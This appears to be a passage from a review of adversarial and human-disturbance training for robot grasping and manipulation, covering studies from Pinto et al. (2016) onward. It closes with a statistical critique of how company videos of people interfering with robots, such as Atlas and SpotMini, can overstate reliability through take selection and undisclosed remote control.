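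A third team that combines people with automated search would be worth adding. The existing methods already depend on people to choose the twelve changes in RoboART or, for some objects, the handle points. A tester could discover in an afternoon that the robot loses track of a mug after a pull to the left, and a program could then try hundreds of angles, distances and timings overnight to find how far the weakness extends.

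## Adversaries as a training signal for grasping

A robot that learns to grasp by trial and error usually counts a grasp as a success if the gripper still holds the object after lifting it. A bottle dangling by its cap then gets the same label as one held firmly around the middle, so the robot has no reason to prefer the firmer grasp. If an adversary tries to dislodge the bottle after each lift, the robot gets a stricter label that distinguishes the two grasps.

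### Shaking and snatching

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, built two such adversaries on a physical two-armed Baxter robot. One arm picked up objects from a table. A neural network took small patches of a camera image and estimated the chance that a grasp at the centre of each patch would succeed at each of 18 gripper angles.

A second network controlled the adversary, taking as input the patch where the gripper had closed, rotated to match the grasp. The shaking adversary moved the arm that held the object. It had 15 possible shakes (three directions for each of five gripper orientations), all at 2 Hz with an amplitude of 25 mm. The snatching adversary grabbed the object with the robot's other arm and pulled, with 36 options for the position and angle of the grab.

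The researchers first trained the grasping network on 40,000 earlier grasps, and the shaking network on the results of random shakes. After that, the robot grasped objects, the adversary attacked each successful grasp with the action it rated most likely to work, and both networks trained on the results. The training target for a grasp was

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the grasp fails,} \\ 1 - \alpha \max_u \Phi(u) & \text{if it holds,} \end{cases}$$

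where $\Phi(u)$ is the adversary network's predicted chance that action $u$ will dislodge the object, and $\alpha$ sets how much that prediction counts.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the robot picks up a bottle twice, once by its cap and once around its middle. The ordinary label would be 1 for both grasps. For the cap grasp, the adversary network predicts that its best shake has a 70% chance of dislodging the bottle, so the target is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65$. For the middle grasp, it predicts only a 10% chance, so the target is 0.95.

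This can change which grasp the robot prefers. If the cap grasp lifts the bottle in 90% of attempts and the middle grasp in 80%, a robot trained on ordinary labels will learn to grasp the cap. With the adversary, the average targets are $0.9 \times 0.65 = 0.585$ for the cap and $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$ for the middle. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.18 reverses the preference.

The target uses the adversary's prediction, so the cap grasp gets 0.65 even if the bottle happens to stay in the gripper during the shake. This reduces the effect of luck, provided the adversary network predicts well.

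### Results with robot adversaries

| Adversary | Grasps attempted | Grasps that held | Objects dislodged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking | 9,000 | 2,400 | 500 |
| Snatching | 2,000 | 700 | 200 |

Few grasps held, partly because the robot was exploring instead of always using its best guess. Pinto and colleagues also reduced the gripping force from its maximum of 35 N to 7 N while collecting these data, to favour the adversary. They compared the result with a network trained on 56,000 ordinary grasps, more than the 51,000 used for the adversarial version, because two arms can collect data faster when they work in parallel than when they compete.

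They then tested the networks on ten new objects, with ten attempts each. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the object 30 cm.

| Training | Weak grip | Full grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The full-grip tests also used rubber on the fingers and ten times as many image patches, so the two columns differ in more than force. In the weak-grip tests, the network trained with an adversary scored only 43% after the first round of shaking, below the network trained without one. It overtook that network in the second round.

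The gains varied by object. With a full grip, the final network did better than the ordinary one on five objects, worse on one and equally well on four. Two toy water guns account for 8 of the 14 percentage points gained, while success with a hand tool fell from ten out of ten attempts to six. If neither network were better, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The weak-grip trials give somewhat stronger evidence, with the final network doing better on seven objects and worse on one (p = 0.07). The adversary probably helped, but ten objects are too few to say by how much.

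The weaker grip may also explain some of the improvement. Most of the ordinary grasps were apparently made with a strong grip. A 7 N grip drops objects that a 35 N grip would hold, so the label is stricter even without an adversary. Training a network on weak grasps with no shaking or snatching would have separated the two effects.

None of the final tests included an adversary. They measured how reliably the robot lifted objects, and a person might still have easily pulled one from its grip.

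### People with a keyboard

Three years later, in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) let people play the adversary. Studies of children and adults mistreating robots partly motivated the work. Participants used a keyboard to apply forces to an object held by a simulated Baxter, and never touched a physical robot.

Each of the 25 participants trained the robot on one of five objects, with five people per object. After each successful grasp, the participant chose one of six directions in which to pull. The researchers fixed the force for each object so that it would break a poor grasp but not a good one. After ten practice attempts, each participant faced five batches of nine grasps over about ten minutes, and the robot learned after each batch. Participants knew they should make the robot fail as often as possible, but not that it was learning from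 them.

The robot received the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it fails to grasp the object,} \\ 1 & \text{if it keeps the object,} \\ 1 - \alpha & \text{if the person dislodges it.} \end{cases}$$

If a person dislodges a particular grasp with probability $q$, the average reward once the grasp has held is $(1-q) \times 1 + q(1-\alpha) = 1 - \alpha q$, which has the same form as the earlier target. However, the individual rewards are noisier. For the bottle held by its cap, the robot would receive 0.5 seven times in ten and 1 otherwise, instead of 0.65 every time, which makes learning harder with only 45 attempts.

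Afterwards, a script tested each trained network on 50 grasps and applied a random disturbance to every object the robot picked up. For comparison, the researchers trained one set of networks against a simulated adversary and another by self-supervision, with no adversary. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts in which the robot grasped the object, then the share in which it still held the object after the disturbance. The figures for people are averages over five participants.

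| Object | Trained with people | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 67% → 40% | 60% → 38% | 14% → 4% |
| Stick | 93% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 50% → 18% |
| T-shape | 64% → 47% | 76% → 54% | 52% → 34% |
| Round nut | 72% → 46% | 54% → 50% | 80% → 40% |
| Half-nut | 40% → 36% | 42% → 38% | 40% → 36% |
| Average | 67% → 47% | 59% → 47% | 47% → 26% |

Training with people beat self-supervision without disturbances (p = 0.001) and with them (p < 0.001). Its results did not differ significantly from those of training with the simulated adversary, although the researchers had expected people to do better.

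Most of the advantage over self-supervision came from the bottle and the stick. Duan and colleagues explain that the robot could easily pick these up without a firm grasp, so ordinary labels did little to improve its grasps. Both nuts have curved areas that are easy to grip well, and the self-trained network found these areas by chance.

### Why people did not clearly beat the program

People can see an object's shape and guess which way to pull. This helped little when the robot held a bottle badly, because a force in almost any direction would dislodge it. A simulated adversary choosing directions blindly would soon succeed too.

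By contrast, several of the robot's grasps on the stick failed only when the force ran along its length. People could work out that direction, while the simulated adversary used up attempts pulling in directions that had no effect. This fits the results, where people outperformed the simulated adversary most on the stick.

The researchers also blame participants who did not behave like adversaries. One participant assigned the stick noticed that the robot struggled to resist some pulls and stopped using them, which in effect helped the robot. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because every network that people trained on the stick did better than the one trained against the simulated adversary, both with and without disturbances.

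A bigger problem is that the simulated adversary and self-supervision baselines each had only one run per object. The reported statistics, $F(16, 38)$, confirm this. For two outcome measures and 15 combinations of object and training method, the second number should equal $2(N - 16)$, where $N$ is the number of training runs. That gives $N = 35$, or 25 runs with people and five for each baseline.

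A single run of a baseline cannot show how much its results vary, so random variation has to be estimated from the runs with people. Those results can vary widely. Networks trained on the T-shape by different people grasped it in 52% to 78% of attempts. The self-trained network's 14% on the bottle could be typical or low by chance. Five runs are also too few to conclude that a simulated adversary is as good as a person.

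The test used random disturbances, which may also have hidden some of the benefit of human training. Only two of the six directions run along the stick, so if all six were equally likely, a grasp that a person could break every time by disturbing it along the stick would survive two thirds of the random tests.

In a later experiment, one of the researchers trained the robot for 200 attempts on all five objects, placed in random positions and orientations. The network then grasped 52% of objects and still held 34% after a random disturbance. A network trained against the simulated adversary for the same number of attempts grasped 28% and held 22%. With 200 test attempts per network, these differences are too large to be testing noise, but each method had only one training run, and the researcher was an expert who knew how the system worked.

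The expert's advantage seems to come from the robot picking up more objects. Of the objects it picked up, the robot kept hold of 65% after training with the expert and 79% after training with the simulated adversary. The averages in the main study follow the same pattern, at 70% and 79%. People may have taught the robot to pick up objects that are harder to hold, or the difference may be chance. Neither experiment shows that training with people produces firmer grasps than training with a program.

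### Random forces and automated adversaries

Later researchers have mostly used cheaper sources of disturbance than people. The simplest is a random force in simulation. In *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025), the force on the hand and tool follows a random walk:

$$F_t = \text{clip}(F_{t-1} + \Delta F_t,\; F_{\min},\; F_{\max}).$$

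Each small random change $\Delta F_t$ adds to the previous force, so a push can build up in one direction, as it does when something leans on the tool. The limits keep the push from becoming too strong to resist. Policies trained this way held the tool more securely.

*Into My Arms* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated robot that carries objects and people. When the researchers disturbed the load at random during training, the robot learned to hold it more tightly, although the reward did not specify a tight hold. When carrying a simulated person, it wrapped one hand over the person's shoulder and pulled them closer to its torso. Random forces are not aimed at weaknesses as an adversary's are, but a simulator can run so many attempts that even a rare direction in which the grip is weak comes up often.

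Researchers have also used automated adversaries for tasks beyond single grasps. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a game against an adversary raised one system's average success with altered object shapes from 74.0% to 84.5% in simulation. Success also rose in ordinary scenes, as it did for Pinto and colleagues' robot.

Training against a simulated adversary can also make a policy more robust to human interference. In *HyperSim* (2026), researchers added adversarial examples from simulation to a policy's training data, then had a person abruptly disturb the target while the robot was working. The policy succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 25% for one trained on ordinary simulated examples.

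### People who disturb a physical robot during training

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, brought human adversaries into physical training. One person steered a robot by remote control to put fruit on a plate, while a second person tried to make this harder by moving the fruit as the gripper approached, moving the plate, or changing the instruction after the grasp. The policy learned from the first person's responses. The adversary was therefore working against the person steering the robot and had no chance to discover the policy's own weaknesses.

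The researchers collected 80 disturbed episodes (96,000 images) and 120 ordinary ones (90,000 images), and trained a separate copy of the same VLA on each set. When an evaluator moved the fruit or plate during the test, the copy trained on disturbed episodes succeeded in 88% of subtasks, while the copy trained on ordinary episodes succeeded in none.

The second copy would have failed these tests even without interference. The fruit could start anywhere in the work area, and this copy scored 0% on such layouts when nobody interfered. Its training data had the fruit near the centre of the table. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy on ordinary demonstrations with widely varied starting positions, so some or all of the benefit could come from that variety rather than from the adversary. They also tested with the same kinds of interference used in training, so the results don't show how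 the policy handles new kinds.

*WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variety alone might achieve. A second robot rearranged the scene between episodes, without trying to make the first one fail, and eight demonstrations yielded 480 additional episodes. Success with varied target positions was 96%, compared with 8% after training on 16 manual demonstrations. The first robot's approach to the object also included small deliberate errors, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much these contributed.

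Disturbed episodes take more human time than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues report similar collection and labelling times per image for both, 45.8 ms and 46.7 ms, but leave out the second person's time. Counting both people throughout each 40-second episode raises the disturbed figure to 79 ms, about 70% more than for ordinary data. The difference in wages may be smaller, because the adversary needs less skill than the person steering the robot.

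In Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, the operator causes the trouble alone. Operators deliberately steered a two-armed robot into bad states, such as a half-dropped object, and then demonstrated how to recover. Every moment in the training data carries a value between 0 and 1. Actions that lead into trouble get 0 and corrections get 1. A failed attempt that lasts $T$ steps gets

$$v_t = V\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3,$$

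where $V$ measures how closely the attempt resembled a success. If $V = 0.8$, the value is 0.58 a tenth of the way through and 0.10 at the halfway point, so the policy can still learn from a good approach that ended badly. On the robot, the policy always receives a value of 1 as an extra input, which steers it towards the actions that had high values in training.

The researchers tested their policies blind, with a person applying one physical disturbance per trial. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations averaged 20% success on pouring water and folding a towel. The average rose to 30% with 50 recoveries per task, 65% with 100 and 75% with 200.

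The values seem to matter as much as the recoveries. In the towel task, a policy trained on the full set without values succeeded in two of ten disturbed trials, while a policy trained with values succeeded in seven. Ten trials per policy is a small sample (p = 0.07), but the result supports the original idea behind robot adversaries, that a robot learns more from a difficult experience when the label reflects how well each part went.

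### People who help, and training at scale

In reinforcement learning on physical robots, people usually help the robot by correcting it. The best-known example is HIL-SERL, one of the methods compared earlier under human interference. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 1.5 hours of such training, a robot inserted a memory card into a computer in 100% of trials, compared with 29% for a policy that only imitated people.

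Helpers can distort the training signal too. Luo and colleagues warn against long corrections that take the robot all the way to success, because the robot then overestimates how well its own actions work. Researchers are still refining training with human corrections. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a robot started with 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks and then practised while people corrected it. The people who pulled towels and moved bins in *RL-100* and *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* were evaluating finished policies.

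Nobody appears to have trained a manipulation policy at scale against people who physically try to defeat it. The nearest candidate is a dataset that the robot maker AGIBOT (2026) announced in *AGIBOT Releases AGIBOT WORLD 2026 Theme 3 for Real-World Robot Reinforcement Learning*. It contains 11,430 physical trajectories from 14 tasks, with 26,493 labelled disturbances and 10,684 corrective human interventions. AGIBOT does not say in the announcement who or what caused the disturbances. Huang and colleagues promised a larger dataset with human adversaries, but it does not seem to have appeared.

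The labour required is one likely reason. Pinto and colleagues' robot made about 11,000 grasps against its two adversaries. At the nine minutes of labour per perturbed rollout estimated earlier, that many grasps against a human adversary would take 1,650 hours. Recoveries are also slow to record by remote control, since someone has to set up each failure, check it, correct it and reset the robot. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people who demonstrated recoveries with their own hands produced about ten times as many usable episodes per hour, though such recordings contain no robot actions to copy.

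Safety is the other obstacle. The staged speed limits described earlier restart with every new version of a policy, but the robot in Duan and colleagues' study updated its policy after every nine grasps. A physical version could not repeat all the stages that often, so people would need a long cord or a force-limited arm throughout. To save labour, a program could handle objects like the bottle, where almost any pull exposes a bad grasp, while people work on objects like the stick.

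## What public interference videos establish

Robot companies have been filming their own staff interfering with robots for at least ten years, and these videos reach far more people than the studies described so far. Each video proves that the robot did what was filmed at least once, under those conditions. Any further conclusion depends mostly on what the company discloses about takes, editing, remote control and training.

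### Hockey sticks, 2016 to 2018

In February 2016, Boston Dynamics released a video of a new version of its humanoid robot Atlas. According to the technology site New Atlas, a person with a hockey stick knocked a box out of the robot's hands and then pushed it away, so Atlas had to go after it. Someone also shoved the robot from behind, and it fell and got up.

The company's description covered the robot's size and sensors but left its autonomy unclear. Ackerman (2016), writing for IEEE Spectrum, noticed that the laser scanner in the robot's head often wasn't spinning outdoors, which suggested that a person was steering. Some of the box lifting looked autonomous. Ackerman also cautioned against inferring much about overall robustness from one video.

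In 2018, Boston Dynamics filmed its four-legged robot SpotMini opening a door with its arm while an engineer interfered. Trusted Reviews' *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini leads the robot resistance against human bullies* describes the engineer knocking the robot's hand off the door handle with a hockey stick, trying to slam the door and dragging the robot away on a leash. Once free, the robot went back, turned the handle, propped the door open with a leg and walked through.

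Crowe (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*, quotes the company's description of the video. A person off camera drove the robot to the door, pointed its hand at the handle and gave a "GO" command, once at the start and again 42 seconds in. After each command, the robot worked without help. The video therefore shows two runs, each from a position a person had chosen. The description doesn't mention how many takes the company filmed.

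Viewers can easily read too much into such scenes. The video can't show why SpotMini pauses at the door, but SlashGear's *Watch Boston Dynamics' Robot Shake Off An Aggressive Human* compares the pauses to those of an intelligent creature planning its actions. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, warns in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a humanoid shape encourages misleading assumptions that a robot arm doing the same thing would not.

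### Atlas with a learned policy

Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert, says in *Transcript for Marc Raibert* (Lex Fridman Podcast) that Atlas's public performances had mostly used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements from a physical model of the robot. An August 2025 video is more relevant to today's policies because it shows a single learned policy controlling Atlas's whole body.

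In that video, Atlas is taking objects out of a box when a person slides the box away with a hockey stick. Atlas pulls it back and carries on. The person then closes one of the lids, and Atlas reopens it. The Toyota Research Institute (2025), which developed the policy with Boston Dynamics, describes the whole video as a long, continuous sequence of tasks. Boston Dynamics calls its video of the full task uncut, but does not make clear whether that includes the disturbances. It does not report the number of takes or a recovery rate, but it does disclose that a language prompt starts each of the task's three stages.

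The company's most useful disclosure is that early versions of the policy could not cope when a part fell on the floor or the bin lid closed, so the team demonstrated recoveries from such disturbances and retrained the policy. This is sensible and fits the earlier evidence that correction data helps most when it covers the situations a policy will face. But it means the training probably included a closed lid. The company does not say whether it also included a box sliding away. A viewer who sees Atlas reopen the lid therefore learns little about how it would handle a disturbance its engineers had not thought of.

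The policy usually carries out 0.8 s of movements before it computes more, so by the earlier formula its response to a shove could take 0.8 s plus the computing time. This delay matters little if the box stops after one push, but a person who kept the box moving would have made the test much harder.

### Manipulation videos in 2026

The start-up Generalist AI published two informative sets of clips in 2026, though neither focuses on people interfering. In April, it showed its GEN-1 model folding 86 T-shirts in a row and packing blocks more than 1,800 consecutive times without intervention. It labelled the T-shirt clip fully autonomous. It reported an average success rate of 99% on its featured tasks and acknowledged that not every task it had tried reached that level.

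The August clips of a newer model come closer to an adversarial test. The company trained the model to put a block into a bowl, using five minutes of demonstrations and a single update to its weights. When paper covered the bowl, the robot could remove the paper, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. In another clip, a Lego brick got stuck to the fingertips of one hand, and the robot pulled it off with the other.

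According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, no paper covered the bowl in those demonstrations. To the company's knowledge, its much larger pretraining dataset did not contain such a task either. This is nearly the opposite of the Atlas disclosure, and it makes the clip better evidence that the policy can handle something new. But the company gives no success rate for removing the paper, and its published averages, 59% after one demonstration and 83% after about 50, are for ten other short tasks.

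A video of a robot completing a task can omit failed attempts. Google DeepMind's July video of Gemini Robotics 2 includes a robot tying up a garbage bag. Google describes the footage as real-time and the robots as fully autonomous, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, but neither label reveals the number of takes. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, citing The Chosun Daily, puts the success rate for tying the bag at 44%. At that rate, three takes would have an 82% chance of producing at least one successful clip.

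### How selection makes a weak robot look strong

If a robot recovers in a share $r$ of takes, the chance that $k$ independent takes include at least one recovery is

$$P(\text{at least one good clip}) = 1 - (1-r)^k.$$

For a robot that recovers 30% of the time, ten takes give $1 - 0.7^{10} = 97\%$.

| True recovery rate | 1 take | 3 takes | 10 takes | 30 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
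| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A company whose robot succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly get a good clip in ten takes too. So if viewers don't know how many takes there were, the clip barely helps them tell the two robots apart.

Suppose the company instead decides in advance to film one continuous take with five disturbances, and to publish it whatever happens. A 90% robot would recover all five times in 59% of such takes, and a 30% robot in only 0.24%. If the robot does recover five times out of five, the lower confidence bound on its recovery rate comes from

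$$r^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 55\%.$$

The result therefore supports a true recovery rate above about 55% at 95% confidence, assuming that the recoveries are independent. Recovery from both disturbances described above for the 2025 Atlas video would support only a rate above 22%, even if the take had been chosen in advance.

The company has to decide to publish a video before filming it. If it films ten takes of five disturbances each and releases the best, a perfect take only supports a success rate above about 35% per disturbance.

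Long runs of successes are harder to obtain by selecting footage. If GEN-1 succeeded on all 86 T-shirts, a robot with a true success rate of 95% would need to attempt about 1,600 shirts, on average, to complete a run that long. With a 90% success rate, it would need about 86,000. The T-shirt video is therefore fairly strong evidence that the robot is reliable when nobody interferes.

Raibert has defended showing only the finished behaviour. One video shows Atlas climbing three big steps, which took 109 filmed tries over about six weeks. He says the robot then succeeded "a high percentage" of the time, and that the company shows "the evolved performance, not everything along the way". This defence is reasonable because engineers kept changing the program between tries, so the early falls don't show how well the final version works. But "a high percentage" could mean 70% or 99%, and viewers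 still need to know how often the final version succeeded.

The company has been more specific about other stunts, giving success rates that are more informative about reliability than the clips themselves. It gave a rate of about 80% in the description of one parkour video, according to Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video*. For another, it wrote that Atlas vaulted a barrier successfully about half the time during filming, Starkville Daily News reports.

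### What would make a video stronger evidence

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous shot | Cuts can hide a restart or a helping hand | The uncut video of Atlas's full task |
| All attempts published | The company can choose its best take | None of the videos above, though Boston Dynamics filmed all 109 tries |
| Outside tester | Staff know which disturbances the robot handles well | A test proposed by the roboticist Rodney Brooks |
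| Perturbations chosen after the policy is frozen | Engineers can train on the same disturbance | The paper-covered bowl, in part |
| Failures shown | Viewers cannot see where the robot's limits are | Boston Dynamics' account of its parkour falls |

Interference videos are the strongest evidence when a company publishes every attempt, because viewers can then calculate the success rate themselves. The count of attempts should start when the engineers stop changing the policy. A continuous shot is much weaker evidence on its own, since a company can film ten and release one.

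A record that includes failures can be stronger evidence for a robot than one that shows none. Eighteen recoveries in 20 published attempts support a true recovery rate above about 72%, while five out of five support only a rate above 55%. To show a rate above 80% without a single failure, a company needs 14 recoveries in a row. At the nine minutes of labour per perturbed rollout estimated earlier, that takes about two hours, which is very little compared with the work of developing a humanoid.

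Companies should also disclose any remote control. Engadget notes that teleoperators controlled Tesla's Optimus robots in a high-profile demonstration. If a hidden operator is steering when someone takes the box away, the recovery shows the operator's skill. Raibert says people criticised the videos of an earlier robot, BigDog, because a human was driving it. He says his team wanted to show how it used its legs to get up a hill and had not thought of autonomy as the point of the videos.

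Brooks, who founded iRobot, proposed a test that would meet several of these criteria. Crowe reports that Brooks would be impressed if someone from outside the company could take the robots by truck to a place of their choice, switch them on and order them to go through a door. In an adversarial version, that person could also hold the door shut.

### Live demonstrations

A livestream shows failures that an editor could easily cut from a 30-second clip. Figure AI livestreamed humanoid robots sorting packages, and the feed had passed three million views after 24 hours. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an outside expert pointed out packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the conveyor.

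The fall of Unitree's H2-X, described earlier, is an even clearer case. Global Times reports that a day before the robot lost part of a leg in a failed side flip, Unitree released a video to show that the robot could jump from a platform about 4 m high and do a flip. Both the video and the fall are evidence, but only the audience at the event saw an unselected attempt.

People sometimes interfere uninvited with robots at public appearances. Ameesha S (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, describes a video in which a man pushes a humanoid, which then appears to kick him. Some viewers thought the robot was defending itself, and others suspected remote control. Without a log of the robot's commands, nobody can tell whether the push had anything to do with the kick. A planned demonstration could record those commands and let volunteers interfere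 only with the objects, using a long tool from behind a barrier.

### The case for filming interference

Raibert's argument for these videos goes back to his early hopping robots. He found that viewers were not impressed by a video of a robot hopping until they had seen how easily it fell over. Interference has a similar effect, because it shows that the robot can do more than replay one sequence of movements in a fixed scene.

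Videos can also show abilities that benchmarks leave out. When a person drags SpotMini back by a leash, the robot has to keep its balance, return to the door and start again. A tabletop benchmark that scores only whether a mug reaches a coaster cannot measure this kind of recovery. Boston Dynamics also filmed a person moving a robot's target mid-task ten years before *LIBERO-MAX* standardised a similar change in simulation. One clip of a robot succeeding at a task is enough to refute the claim that no robot can do it, even if the clip took many takes.

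Nguyen and colleagues likewise accept company demonstrations, including Generalist AI's, as a sign of what robot policies might do, but treat reliability as a separate question that still needs physical trials. They have pledged 10,000 hours of free evaluation to academic laboratories and partners, and some of those hours could go to copying the disturbances in company videos. A hockey stick and a cardboard box cost very little. After receiving the policy, an outside team could choose when and in which directions to shove the box.
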